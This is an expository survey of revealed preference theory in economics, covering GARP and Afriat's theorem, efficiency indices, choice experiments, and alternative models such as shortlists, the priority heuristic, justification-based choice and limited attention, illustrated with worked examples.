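With this assumption, prices can reveal strict preferences. Suppose a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost less. She could have bought y with a little more of everything, and this larger bundle is better than y. Since she bought x instead, x is at least as good as the larger bundle, and therefore better than y.

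The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, applies this reasoning to chains of purchases. If a chain leads from x to y, then x must cost at least as much as y at the prices the shopper faced when she bought y. Unlike the strong axiom, GARP allows her to buy different bundles that she likes equally.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that increases with every good rationalizes it. (Afriat used an equivalent condition, which Hal Varian restated as GARP in 1982.) He also proved that one can then always find a utility function that is continuous and concave, meaning that the utility of the average of two bundles is at least the average of their utilities. So, as Choi and colleagues note in the appendix to an experiment described below, if any utility function rationalizes choices from ordinary budgets,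 we cannot use those choices to reject the hypothesis that the function is continuous and concave.

Consider two shoppers, Ann and Ben, who each spend 10 on bread and milk on Monday and again on Tuesday. On Monday a loaf costs 2 and a pint of milk costs 1. On Tuesday the prices are the other way round. Bundles list loaves first and pints second:

| | Monday's purchase | Tuesday's purchase | Cost of Tuesday's bundle on Monday | Cost of Monday's bundle on Tuesday |
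|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | 8 | 8 |
| Ben | (2, 6) | (6, 2) | 14 | 14 |

Ann buys more of whichever good is more expensive. On each day she could have bought the other day's bundle for 8, so each bundle is revealed strictly preferred to the other, and she violates GARP. On each day Ben could not afford the bundle he bought on the other day, so his purchases don't reveal which bundle he prefers, and he satisfies GARP.

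Afriat's proof constructs a utility function from two numbers for each purchase *i*: the utility *Uᵢ* of the bundle, and a positive number *λᵢ*, the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion. Write *pᵢ·x* for the cost of bundle *x* at the prices of purchase *i*. For every pair of purchases, the numbers must satisfy

> *Uⱼ* ≤ *Uᵢ* + *λᵢ*(*pᵢ·xⱼ* − *pᵢ·xᵢ*).

In words, bundle *j* can be better than bundle *i* by at most what its extra cost was worth on occasion *i*. If *j* was cheaper then, it must be worse. Utility numbers that meet this condition exist if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) therefore treats GARP and the feasibility of an equivalent linear programming problem as interchangeable tests.

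For Ann, Monday's prices require *U*(Tuesday) ≤ *U*(Monday) − 2*λ*(Monday), and Tuesday's prices require *U*(Monday) ≤ *U*(Tuesday) − 2*λ*(Tuesday). Each bundle would have to be worse than the other, so no numbers satisfy both inequalities.

For Ben the differences in cost are +4 instead of −2, and it is enough to set both utilities to 10 and both *λ*s to 1. The utility of any other bundle is the lowest value that the right-hand side of the inequality gives it. With *b* loaves and *m* pints this is

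> *u*(*b*, *m*) = the smaller of 2*b* + *m* and *b* + 2*m*.

Both of Ben's purchases have a utility of 10. On Monday he could afford only bundles with 2*b* + *m* ≤ 10, and on Tuesday only bundles with *b* + 2*m* ≤ 10, so on neither day could he afford a bundle with a higher utility. The function therefore rationalizes his purchases. Setting Tuesday's utility to 13 would work just as well, so we can't tell from the data which of the two bundles Ben likes better.

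### Measuring how far choices fall short

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single inconsistent choice in a long record is enough to fail it. Afriat therefore proposed a measure of how close a shopper comes to passing, called the *critical cost efficiency index*. For a given fraction *e*, a bundle counts as rejected only if it would have cost no more than *e* times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the violations disappear. Ann's index is 0.8. When *e* is 0.9, her budget of 10 counts as 9, which is still more than the other bundle's price of 8. When *e* is 0.8, her budget counts as 8, exactly the price of the other bundle, so her purchases no longer reveal a strict preference in either direction.

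An index of 0.8 means that some utility function ranks each of Ann's purchases above anything more than 20% cheaper. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) proves that the same number measures how close a shopper comes to minimizing the cost of whatever level of utility she reaches. But *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that even someone who buys a large bundle when prices are high and a small one when they are low can get a perfect score, because she may want more food during a festival.

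Other indices would score Ann differently. The *money pump index* measures the share of her spending that a trader could extract from her. He could buy each of her two bundles on the day it costs 8 and sell it to her on the day she pays 10, gaining 4 on sales of 20, or 20%. The *Houtman–Maks index* is the largest share of purchases that are consistent with each other, which for Ann is one out of two.

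### Could a random shopper pass?

Ben's success is weak evidence that he maximizes anything, because a shopper who picked a point on each day's budget line at random would satisfy GARP eight times in nine. She can afford Monday's purchase on Tuesday only if it contains more than 3⅓ loaves, which is true of a third of the points on Monday's line. The chance that she can afford Tuesday's purchase on Monday is also a third. She violates GARP only when both happen, which has a probability of one in nine.

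The *power* of a test here is the chance that someone choosing at random fails it. Stephen Bronars proposed this benchmark in 1987, building on work by Gary Becker. Power depends on how the budget lines cross. If a shopper's income rises while prices stay the same, the lines never cross and nobody who spends the whole budget can fail. An experimenter can choose lines that cross often, which is one reason to run these tests in a laboratory.

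### Experiments

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known large experiment, with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account by choosing a spot on a budget line. The lines varied at random, so giving up a point in one account sometimes added more than a point to the other and sometimes less. At the end, the computer selected one round and one of the two accounts, with equal chances, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in that account.

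Only 269 participants (22.8%) had no violations of GARP. The average efficiency index was 0.881, and 534 participants scored above 0.95, the threshold Varian had suggested for treating choices as close enough to consistent with GARP. The index has no natural cut-off, so Choi and colleagues compared these scores with those of 25,000 simulated participants who chose at random. Every simulated participant violated GARP, and their average index was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5% of the simulated ones, so random choice doesn't explain the real participants' scores.

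On average, the oldest participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than the youngest, and those on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those on high incomes. After controlling for income, education and other characteristics, Choi and colleagues found that a household had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of its finances scored one standard deviation higher. They concluded that the index measures a decision-making ability that applies across different areas of life.

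Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested that idea by comparing the same people's choices in an experiment and in a supermarket. From 6,144 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 months, 1,055 took part in an experiment with 22 rounds of the same general kind. The average index was almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but a person's score in one setting was not correlated with their score in the other.

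The average scores are similar but mean very different things. Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets fixed, shuffled the shares she spent on each good between rounds, and counted how often the shuffled record scored higher than the real one. By this test, at the 5% level, 77% of the participants were approximate utility maximizers in the experiment, but only 23% were in the supermarket. A shopper who spends nearly the same share of her budget on meat every month gets a high score whether or not her shares are shuffled. Completely random shares, the benchmark Bronars proposed, vary much more and are easier to beat.

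The supermarket test also assumes more than the experiment does. It treats a person's tastes as constant over two years, ignores all her other purchases, and counts all meat, from pork to chicken, as a single good. A violation may result from one of these simplifications.

Noise in the supermarket scores could explain why they didn't correlate with the scores from the experiment, since the correlations between supermarket scores from different years were only 0.11 to 0.19. But when Chen and colleagues added assumptions about the form of people's preferences, the correlations within the supermarket data rose substantially, and the scores still didn't correlate with those from the experiment. The wealth result may well be right, but it looks doubtful that one general skill explains it. However, in a second experiment with 302 other customers, scores for dividing money between risky accounts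 had a correlation of 0.41 with scores for sharing money with a stranger and 0.31 with scores for buying food.

*The development gap in economic rationality of future elites* (Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues, 2023) reports that most students at leading universities in both the United States and Africa made choices that were generally rationalizable, though the US students scored substantially higher on these tests.

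Fewer people fully satisfy GARP when the test is harder. When there are only two goods, any violation of GARP includes two purchases that conflict directly, so no one in the Dutch experiment could violate it only through a longer cycle. An experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2014) had three goods and 50 rounds, and *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports that only 20 of the 154 participants in that experiment satisfied GARP.

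### Preferences over uncertain acts

The participants in these experiments did not know which account would pay, so they were choosing between gambles. The basic test ignores this uncertainty. For the three-good experiment, *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) counts a participant's choices as rationalizable if some utility function over the three payoffs fits them, without reference to probabilities.

A theory of choice under uncertainty adds them. Its options are *acts*, each of which yields an outcome for every possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, means staying dry if it rains and carrying a useless umbrella if it doesn't. In the theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954, the agent has a utility for each outcome and a belief about how probable each state is. The linking law is that she chooses the act with the highest expected utility, the average of its utilities weighted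 by those probabilities. Beliefs are thus a second hidden entity, and Savage gave axioms on preferences over acts under which suitable beliefs and utilities exist. (Telling the two apart from choices is a further problem.)

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) compares Afriat's theorem with an older result about beliefs by Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. She would pay $1.20 for the two tickets, which together always return one dollar. De Finetti showed that an agent's betting prices avoid guaranteed losses of this kind if and only if some assignment of probabilities accounts for those prices. Like Afriat's theorem, this result turns a claim about something hidden into a condition on what an observer can see.

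Expected utility rules out some behaviour that preference maximization allows. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". A ranking of the four bets can rationalize these choices, but expected utility cannot, because the first choice requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse.

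Allowing beliefs to vary can also rationalize behaviour that would otherwise look like a mistake. In the Dutch experiment, a participant who put every point in the blue account in every round would satisfy GARP perfectly. But when the budget line offered 50 blue points or 100 red ones, she would have chosen an even chance of 50 over an even chance of 100. To detect choices like this, Choi and colleagues combined each participant's record with its mirror image, in which the two accounts swap places, and recalculated the index. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This test is fair only because the experimenters told participants that the accounts were equally likely to pay. Without stated odds, expected utility could have rationalized the all-blue record with a belief that blue was certain to pay.

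## What can be explained by priorities among criteria instead?

Theories of priority explain choices by procedures that apply criteria in a fixed order. For example, a recruiter might first reject applicants who lack a skill that others on the list have, and then pick the best of those who remain. She doesn't reconsider anyone she rejected at the first step, however good they are in other respects. Some of these procedures produce choices that no ranking could, while others produce the same choices as a ranking.

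### Shortlists

In the *rational shortlist method* of Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, the hidden entities are two criteria and their order of priority. A criterion here is a set of comparisons in which one option beats another. It can leave some pairs uncompared, and its comparisons need not be transitive. The linking law has two steps:

1. The agent drops every option that some other option on the menu beats by the first criterion. The remaining options are her shortlist.
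2. She drops every option on the shortlist that another shortlisted option beats by the second criterion, and chooses the one that is left.

Manzini and Mariotti illustrate this with a driver who has three routes to work, A, B and C, some of which are sometimes closed. C is the shortest and B the longest. B has less traffic than C, but he finds it hard to compare A's traffic with that on either of the others. He looks at traffic first and length second. He takes A over B because A is shorter, B over C because B has less traffic, and C over A because C is shorter. When all three routes are open, he rules out C because B has less traffic, and then takes A over B because A is shorter.

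These are the cycle data with routes in place of dishes. Two criteria, applied in order, rationalize the second diner's choices. The first ranks steak above frogs' legs and makes no other comparison, so she chooses steak from that pair. The second ranks salmon above steak and frogs' legs above salmon, which settles the other two pairs. On the full menu, the presence of steak leads her to eliminate frogs' legs, the only dish that beats salmon, and she then chooses salmon over steak.

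Choosing like this can be sensible. Suppose an arbitrator must pick one of three ways to divide some goods. Division *c* leaves someone better off than *a* does and no one worse off, but no other two divisions can be ranked this way. He considers *a* fairer than *b*, and *b* fairer than *c*. He first rules out any division that is worse for someone and better for no one than another available division, then picks the fairest of those left. He therefore takes *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. From all three, he rules out *a* and takes *b*. His choices form a cycle and violate WARP, although few people would object to his procedure.

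Shortlists cannot explain the dinner data, because the first diner chooses salmon from both of its pairs. No dish can beat salmon by the first criterion, or he would have chosen that dish over salmon when only those two were available. Salmon therefore makes the shortlist on the full menu. If another dish does too, the first criterion doesn't separate it from salmon. Since he chose salmon from that pair, the second criterion must rank salmon higher. So the theory predicts salmon from the full menu, but the diner takes steak. Manzini and Mariotti show that adding more criteria doesn't help, because with any number of criteria in a fixed order, an option that wins all its pairs also wins on the full menu.

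Of the 24 choice functions on three options, shortlists rationalize 12. A ranking rationalizes six of these, and the other six contain a cycle. In each of the 12 that shortlists rule out, one option wins both its pairs and then loses on the full menu. For larger sets of options, Manzini and Mariotti prove that shortlists rationalize a choice function if and only if it satisfies two conditions:

- *Expansion*: if the agent chooses x from each of two menus, she also chooses x when the menus are combined.
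- *Weak WARP*: if she chooses x from {x, y} and from some larger menu that contains y, she doesn't choose y from any menu in between.

The first diner violates Expansion because he takes salmon from {salmon, steak} and from {salmon, frogs' legs}, but not when all three are on the menu. Weak WARP allows added dishes to change a choice, but it limits how. In Manzini and Mariotti's example, someone takes steak over fish when these are the only dishes, and still takes steak when the menu adds a long list of pizzas. Weak WARP then rules out her taking fish when the menu adds only a few of those pizzas.

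The theory is testable because the agent applies the criteria in the same order for every menu. If the agent could apply a different criterion to each menu, any pattern of choices would be consistent with the theory.

Manzini and Mariotti also apply shortlists to a well-known puzzle. People often take a smaller sum soon over a larger sum later, but switch to the larger sum when both payments are delayed equally. The standard model, in which people choose by value discounted at a constant rate, cannot explain this switch. Suppose instead that someone discounts at a constant rate but chooses by discounted value only when the difference is large enough, and otherwise takes the larger sum. Say she values money a year away at 80% of the same sum today, and needs a difference of more than €10. She takes €100 now over €110 in a year, which is worth €88 to her. If both payments are delayed by five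 years, their discounted values are about €33 and €29. The difference is too small for the first criterion, so she takes the €110.

Even when a shortlist fits the choices, those choices generally determine the two criteria only in part, as Dutta and Horan (2013) show in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*. In the cycle data, steak must beat frogs' legs by the first criterion, since otherwise the frogs' legs would reach the shortlist and beat the salmon. By the same reasoning, frogs' legs must beat salmon by the second criterion only. But the comparison of salmon with steak could belong to either criterion without changing what the diner orders.

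### How common are cycles?

Cycles are common in experiments that offer people two options at a time. Manzini and Mariotti cite one by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in which 64% of subjects produced at least one cycle among three options. They also cite a study of gray jays choosing among raisins at different distances down a tube. Every bird took one nearby raisin over two farther away, and those two over three farther still, but no bird took the one raisin over the three.

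An experiment with only two-option menus can't reveal behaviour like the first diner's, because detecting it requires seeing what the person chooses from the larger menu. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *Categorize Then Choose*, therefore recorded complete choice functions. Their subjects, students in Trento, chose among plans that paid €48 in instalments over nine months. The payments rose in one plan, fell in another and stayed equal in a third, while the fourth left most of the money to the end. The students chose from all 11 menus of these four plans, once with two instalments and once with three. For 102 students, the computer drew one of the 22 menus at the end, and they received the plan they had chosen from it. Another 56 received only a fee for turning up.

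Among the 102 paid students, 17 had a cycle in their choices from pairs, but 51 rejected a plan from some menu even though they had chosen it over each of the others separately. In the unpaid group, the numbers were 4 and 22. Shortlists can't explain the second kind of inconsistency, which was much more common in both groups.

Preference maximization accounted for all the choices of 48 of the paid students, and shortlists accounted for all the choices of 51. Giving up the single ranking therefore accounted for only three more students, and for no more in the unpaid group. The students chose among payment plans, which are easy to compare, and cycles may matter more when options differ in many ways. Still, the results suggest that a theory of priorities should allow the way people choose to change as menus get larger.

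### Checklists

A ranking can sometimes explain the behaviour of someone who uses several criteria. Several models in marketing and psychology describe a consumer who goes through a list of desirable properties in order. In *A million answers to twenty questions*, Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti show that choosing by such a checklist is nearly equivalent to maximizing a utility function.

The theory assumes that the agent has an unobserved checklist of properties, in a fixed order. At each property, she keeps the options that have it and drops the rest. If no remaining option has the property, she drops nothing and moves on. Suppose someone booking a hotel looks first for a sea view, then for breakfast, then for parking. If a hotel gets 4 points for a sea view, 2 for breakfast and 1 for parking, each property is worth more than all the later ones together, so the hotels that survive the checklist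 are always those with the most points. The points are a utility function, so her choices satisfy WARP.

Each additional property doubles the number of hotel types she can distinguish, so 20 yes-or-no properties give 1,048,576 types. Mandler and colleagues conclude that a checklist is a quick way to maximize utility, since someone who answers 20 simple questions in order can behave as if she had ranked a million alternatives.

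A checklist can't produce the cycle data, even though it also applies criteria in a fixed order. A property divides *all* the options into those that have it and those that don't. If steak has some property and frogs' legs lack it, then salmon must either have it and beat frogs' legs, or lack it and lose to steak. The second diner's first criterion compares steak with frogs' legs without ranking salmon against either, which no property can do.

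### The priority heuristic

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, applied the idea of ordered criteria to gambles. In their theory, someone choosing between two gambles with only gains never multiplies a payoff by its probability. She compares the gambles on one feature at a time:

1. *Minimum gain.* If the minimum gains differ by at least about a tenth of the largest gain on offer, she takes the gamble with the higher minimum.
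2. *Probability of the minimum gain.* If these probabilities differ by at least 10 percentage points, she takes the gamble with the lower one.
3. *Maximum gain.* Otherwise she takes the gamble with the higher maximum.

The hidden entities are the order of these features and the two thresholds. The theory fixes them the same way for everybody, so it does not allow for differences in taste.

Its best-known success is with a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised, here in a version from Kahneman and Tversky (1979):

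| | Option | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | A | 2,400 for certain |
| | B | 2,500 with probability 33%, 2,400 with probability 66%, otherwise nothing |
| Second pair | C | 2,400 with probability 34%, otherwise nothing |
| | D | 2,500 with probability 33%, otherwise nothing |

Most people choose A from the first pair and D from the second. No one who maximizes expected utility could do this. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, choosing A means that 34% of the utility of 2,400 exceeds 33% of the utility of 2,500, and choosing D means the reverse.

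The priority heuristic yields both choices. In the first pair, the minimum gains are 2,400 and 0. They differ by more than 250, a tenth of the largest gain, so the person takes A. In the second pair, both minimum gains are 0, and their probabilities, 66% and 67%, are too close to decide between the options. She therefore compares the maximum gains, 2,400 and 2,500, and takes D.

These two choices refute expected utility, but a ranking of the four gambles can still rationalize them. The heuristic also predicts choices that no ranking can rationalize. For example, a person may be offered pairs of these three gambles: a 40% chance of 500, a 46% chance of 450 and a 52% chance of 400. The first two probabilities differ by only 6 percentage points, so she takes the chance of 500. She takes the chance of 450 over the chance of 400 for the same reason. But the first and last probabilities differ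 by 12 points, so she takes the chance of 400 over the chance of 500, which completes a cycle.

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 problems from four earlier datasets. It predicted the majority's choice in 87% of them, outperforming cumulative prospect theory, in which people weight payoffs by distorted probabilities. That is impressive for a rule with no adjustable parameters. However, predicting the majority's choice doesn't show how any individual chose.

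Critics tested the heuristic more directly. Glöckner and Betsch (2008) used gambles for which the heuristic and cumulative prospect theory make different predictions, and found that cumulative prospect theory predicted choices better. Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008) recorded the order in which people uncovered payoffs and probabilities on a screen. Their subjects often moved between a payoff and its own probability, as one would expect from people who combine the two. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) looked for the cycles the heuristic predicts and found very few people who produced them reliably.

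The heuristic also makes strange selections in some easy choices. A 50% chance of 100 and a 39% chance of 1,000 differ by 11 points in the probability of winning nothing, so the heuristic selects the chance of 100. Brandstätter and colleagues replied that they intended it for difficult choices, in which neither gamble is clearly better on average. This restriction excludes the counterexample, but it means that people must already have some idea of the gambles' overall value before they know whether to use the heuristic.

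### Choosing what one can justify

In the theory of Cherepanov and colleagues, the hidden entities are the agent's preference over the options and a set of criteria, each of which ranks some options above others. The agent can justify an option to herself if at least one criterion ranks it above everything else on the menu. The linking law is that she takes the option she most prefers among those she can justify. No criterion has priority over another, since any one of them is enough to justify an option, but being justifiable has priority over being preferred.

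In one example, a woman would rather see a film than work, and would rather work than visit a relative in hospital. She can tell herself that her work is urgent and she ought to do it, or that it isn't urgent and the hospital visit should come first, then the film, then work. If she can only work or see the film, the second story justifies the film, so she sees it. When the visit is also possible, neither story puts the film first. She can then justify only work or the visit, and she works because she prefers it to the visit.

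The first diner's choices follow the same pattern. Suppose he prefers salmon to steak and steak to frogs' legs. One criterion ranks frogs' legs above salmon and salmon above steak, while another ranks them in the reverse order.

| Menu | First criterion justifies | Second criterion justifies | He takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| salmon, steak | salmon | steak | salmon |
| steak, frogs' legs | frogs' legs | steak | steak |
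| salmon, frogs' legs | frogs' legs | salmon | salmon |
| salmon, steak, frogs' legs | frogs' legs | steak | steak |

Salmon is in the middle by both criteria, so he can't justify it when all three dishes are available.

The theory can also rationalize the cycle data. Suppose the second diner prefers frogs' legs to salmon and salmon to steak. One criterion ranks steak first, then frogs' legs, then salmon. The other ranks salmon first, then steak, then frogs' legs. She can justify her favourite dish, frogs' legs, only when steak is not on the menu. Her choices therefore form a cycle, although her preference is an ordinary ranking.

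The theory rationalizes all 24 choice functions on three options, so it is testable only with four or more. Suppose a diner chooses salmon from {salmon, steak}, steak when the menu also has frogs' legs, and salmon again when it has lobster as well. If he can justify salmon on the menu of four, he can also justify it on the menu of three, where it has fewer rivals. He chose steak there, so he must prefer steak to salmon. But he can also justify steak on the menu of two, so he should have chosen it there. His choices violate Weak WARP. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that, if the preference need not be transitive, the theory can rationalize exactly the choices that satisfy this condition. If the preference must be a ranking, the theory rules out somewhat more.

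The step from four dishes to three assumes that whatever a person can justify choosing from a menu, she can still justify when other options disappear. This isn't always plausible. Cherepanov and colleagues take an example from Sen of someone who feels awkward about taking the most comfortable chair. She is happy to take the second most comfortable chair until someone removes the best one, which makes hers the most comfortable. The theory excludes such a constraint. It can still rationalize her choices from three chairs, which have the same form as the dinner data, but only on the assumption that she prefers the least comfortable chair to the middle one.

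#### What the choices reveal about preference

A theory with both preferences and constraints makes it harder to infer either one. Cherepanov and colleagues discuss an experiment by Snyder and others (1979), in which people chose whether to watch a film alone or with someone in a wheelchair. They tended to choose company when both options showed the same film, but to watch alone when the films were different. The usual interpretation is that they wanted to avoid the disabled person and the difference in films gave them an excuse.

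The theory can describe such a person, who prefers being alone but can't justify it when the films are the same. But Cherepanov and colleagues construct another person who makes the same choices even though she prefers the company. She watches the other film alone because she can't justify passing it up. To decide between these accounts, an investigator must know what the person could justify, and can't tell this from her choices alone. What she says about helping others, for example, could provide evidence.

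Such evidence can also count against using the theory at all. In a field study of university fundraising, some donors gave a small sum when the university asked for one, but gave nothing when it asked for either a small or a large sum. The theory can explain this if those donors couldn't justify a small gift once a large one was mentioned. Cherepanov and colleagues find it more plausible that the donors could still justify a small gift, and conclude that rationalization in their sense is a poor explanation here.

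In Eyster, Li and Ridout's theory of people who defend their past choices, two people with the same tastes and the same menu may choose differently because they made different decisions earlier.

#### How well does the theory fit?

Manzini and Mariotti tested the theory on the students who chose payment plans, alongside their own theory, *categorize then choose*, in which the agent dismisses whole categories of options before comparing what remains. Given a long list of restaurants, for example, someone might consider only the Italian ones, even though she would choose a particular Mexican restaurant over any of them in a direct comparison. This theory can also explain the dinner data. When salmon and frogs' legs are both on the menu, the diner could group them as food from the water and dismiss that category in favour of steak.

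The table gives the share of students whose choices each theory rationalizes in full. The last two theories require the agent's preference to be a ranking.

| Theory | 102 paid students | 56 unpaid students |
|---|---|---|
| Preference maximization | 47.1% | 60.7% |
| Shortlists | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Categorize then choose | 65.7% | 82.1% |
| Justification | 71.6% | 85.7% |

Part of the improvement in fit comes from the newer theories permitting more behaviour. Weak WARP allows 9,024 of the 20,736 choice functions on four options, while preference maximization allows 24. To correct for this, Manzini and Mariotti use a measure by Reinhard Selten, which subtracts the share of all possible behaviour that a theory allows from the share of people it fits. For the paid students, preference maximization scores 0.47 and justification scores 0.53. The correction shrinks justification's lead from more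 than 24 percentage points to about six, so most of its advantage in fit comes from ruling out less. Justification also stays ahead in the unpaid group, by 0.67 to 0.61.

### The polite guest

Sen's polite guest would like more cake but never takes the largest slice on offer, so she takes the second largest. If only a small and a medium slice are left, she takes the small one. When there is also a large slice, she takes the medium one. These choices violate WARP, even though she isn't confused about what she wants.

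Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explain choices like hers by how the agent sees the options. Their theory has two hidden entities. The first specifies which properties matter to the agent in each situation, called the *motivationally salient* properties. The second is a preference over bundles of properties. The linking law is that the agent sees each option as the bundle of its salient properties and chooses an option whose bundle she most prefers.

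For the guest, the salient properties are a slice's size and whether taking it would be polite, meaning that it isn't the largest slice on offer. She ranks the possible bundles as follows, with the best first:

> medium and polite; small and polite; large; medium; small.

She puts any polite choice above any impolite one, and within each group she prefers more cake. (No large slice is ever polite here, because there are only three sizes and one slice of each.) Her choices then follow:

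| Menu | How she sees the slices | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| small, medium | small and polite; medium | small |
| medium, large | medium and polite; large | medium |
| small, large | small and polite; large | small |
| small, medium, large | small and polite; medium and polite; large | medium |

The medium slice is the same piece of cake in the first and last rows, but taking it is polite only in the last. Her preference over bundles is the same in every row.

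These choices follow the same pattern as the dinner choices, with small, medium and large in place of salmon, steak and frogs' legs. The man in the restaurant would have chosen the same dishes if he had always ordered the second most expensive one.

Dietrich and List describe several other dinner guests, who choose fruit from a basket. Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of any kind, and otherwise takes the largest. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple. Chocoholic Coco doesn't care which fruit he gets unless the basket contains a chocolate-covered one. The smell of chocolate makes him hungry enough to want the largest fruit. Weak-willed William is as polite as Pauline until he smells chocolate, which makes him forget his manners and take the largest fruit.

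All three respond to the context, but in different ways. Pauline always cares about the same properties, one of which depends on what else is in the basket. The properties Coco cares about change with the situation. William's behaviour combines the two. Standard theory counts all three as inconsistent. Dietrich and List suggest that Pauline's kind of context-dependence is often a mark of sophisticated choice, such as following a norm, while Coco's often goes with limited rationality.

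Which choices the theory rules out depends on the list of properties that the theorist allows. If the list contains just size and politeness, the guest must treat two slices of the same size alike whenever both are polite or neither is, so she can't insist on the one with a cherry. Her choices among bundles must also fit together much as choices among options do in the standard theory. A longer list makes these conditions easier to meet, and Dietrich and List warn against listing every logically possible property.

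One could try to keep the standard theory by describing the options differently, so that "the medium slice when it is polite" and "the medium slice when it is rude" count as two options. Dietrich and List object that the observer doesn't know in advance which properties the guest cares about, and has to infer them from her choices. The new description would also miss that the slice is the same in both cases. In an earlier paper, *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), Dietrich and List concede part of the point, observing that any specification of the options already contains a hypothesis, left implicit in standard theory, about how the agent tells them apart.

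### How much of the preference remains?

The priority heuristic relies least on preferences over options. It assumes that people want larger gains and better chances of getting them, but not that they choose from a ranking of gambles. An agent who uses a checklist also doesn't start from a ranking, but a ranking summarizes the resulting choices, so an economist could use it to predict them without knowing about the checklist.

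Shortlists replace one ranking with two sets of comparisons, or criteria, either of which may be incomplete or contain cycles. Which criterion, if either, is the agent's preference depends on what the criteria represent. Dutta and Horan describe a survey in which people must pick one product even when they have no view about which is better. The first criterion is then their preference, and the second is a rule for breaking ties. In another of their examples, products compete for a shopper's attention and she then chooses among those she has noticed, so the second criterion is her preference. The same two criteria in the same order would produce the same choices on either reading, so an adviser who wanted to give these people what they prefer would need to know which reading was right.

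Dietrich and List define preferences over bundles of properties instead of options. They think this explains choices better. Saying that someone became a teacher because she preferred teaching to banking explains very little, whereas the properties she cares about might explain why she chose it. They also hope to predict choices among new options that combine familiar properties. But they note that their theory has an equivalent form in which the guest has preferences over the slices of cake themselves, and these preferences change with the menu.

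Cherepanov and colleagues keep the whole ranking and add a constraint that can prevent a person from acting on it. Applied to the man in the restaurant, their theory implies that he prefers salmon to steak, because he chose salmon when he could certainly have justified steak. In Luce and Raiffa's story, however, he prefers steak to salmon, provided that he trusts the kitchen.

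## What can be explained by the agent's information or attention instead?

The man in Luce and Raiffa's restaurant switches from salmon to steak because he takes the frogs' legs as a sign of a good kitchen. His belief about the kitchen changes while his tastes stay the same. A theory that includes beliefs among its hidden entities can therefore rationalize his choices.

### Menus that carry information

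Suppose steak is worth 10 to him if the kitchen is good and 0 if it is bad, while salmon is worth 5 and frogs' legs 1 in either case. He thinks the kitchen has a 0.4 chance of being good, and he knows that only good kitchens serve frogs' legs. The linking law is that he learns what he can from the menu and then orders the dish with the highest expected utility.

| Menu | Chance of a good kitchen | Salmon | Steak | Frogs' legs | He takes |
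|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salmon, steak | 0.4 | 5 | 4 | | salmon |
| steak, frogs' legs | 1 | | 10 | 1 | steak |
| salmon, frogs' legs | 1 | 5 | | 1 | salmon |
| salmon, steak, frogs' legs | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 | steak |

These are the dinner data. He violates WARP over dishes, but he maximizes expected utility on every menu. (The absence of frogs' legs may itself be a bad sign, which would put the chance in the first row below 0.4. That would only make steak less attractive there.)

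In an example from Sen with the same pattern, an acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she would rather accept than go home. But if he offers her either tea or heroin, she goes home, because she has learned something about him from the offer. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, cites this example to illustrate Sen's idea that a menu can have "epistemic importance".

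The same explanation doesn't work for the cycle data. Three of the four menus include frogs' legs, so the second diner has the same belief about the kitchen on all three and should rank the dishes the same way each time. But on those menus she takes steak over frogs' legs, frogs' legs over salmon, and salmon over steak. One could still suppose that she learns something different from each menu, but that would explain any choices at all. An economist who appeals to the information in menus therefore has to specify what the agent could learn from each one.

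### Options the agent overlooks

An agent may also pass over an option because she hasn't noticed it. Someone using a search engine might look only at the first page of results and choose the best one there, although she would have preferred one on the second page. Marketing researchers call the options she notices her *consideration set*.

In *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012), the hidden entities are a ranking without ties and a consideration set for each menu. The linking law is that the agent takes the highest-ranked option in her consideration set. Without a restriction on what she can overlook, this theory would fit any choices with any ranking, since she might notice only the option she takes. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore impose one condition, that her consideration set stays the same when an option she doesn't notice is removed from the menu.

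Many ordinary habits satisfy this condition. A manager might consider only the three cheapest suppliers, and a car buyer might consider only the cheapest, the safest and the most fuel-efficient car. If a supplier outside the cheapest three goes out of business, the manager still considers the same three. Someone who has never heard of a particular computer won't notice when it sells out. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) argue that any theory of inattention should imply that removing an unnoticed option doesn't affect the choice. But the condition can fail if the agent decides what to consider partly by using information from the menu itself.

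The condition lets an observer infer preferences from changes in choice. Suppose an agent takes x from a menu, but takes something else when y is no longer available. Removing y must have changed her consideration set, because otherwise x would still have been the best option in it. So she must have noticed y, and since she took x anyway, she prefers x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that an observer can infer only the preferences found in this way and those that follow from them by transitivity.

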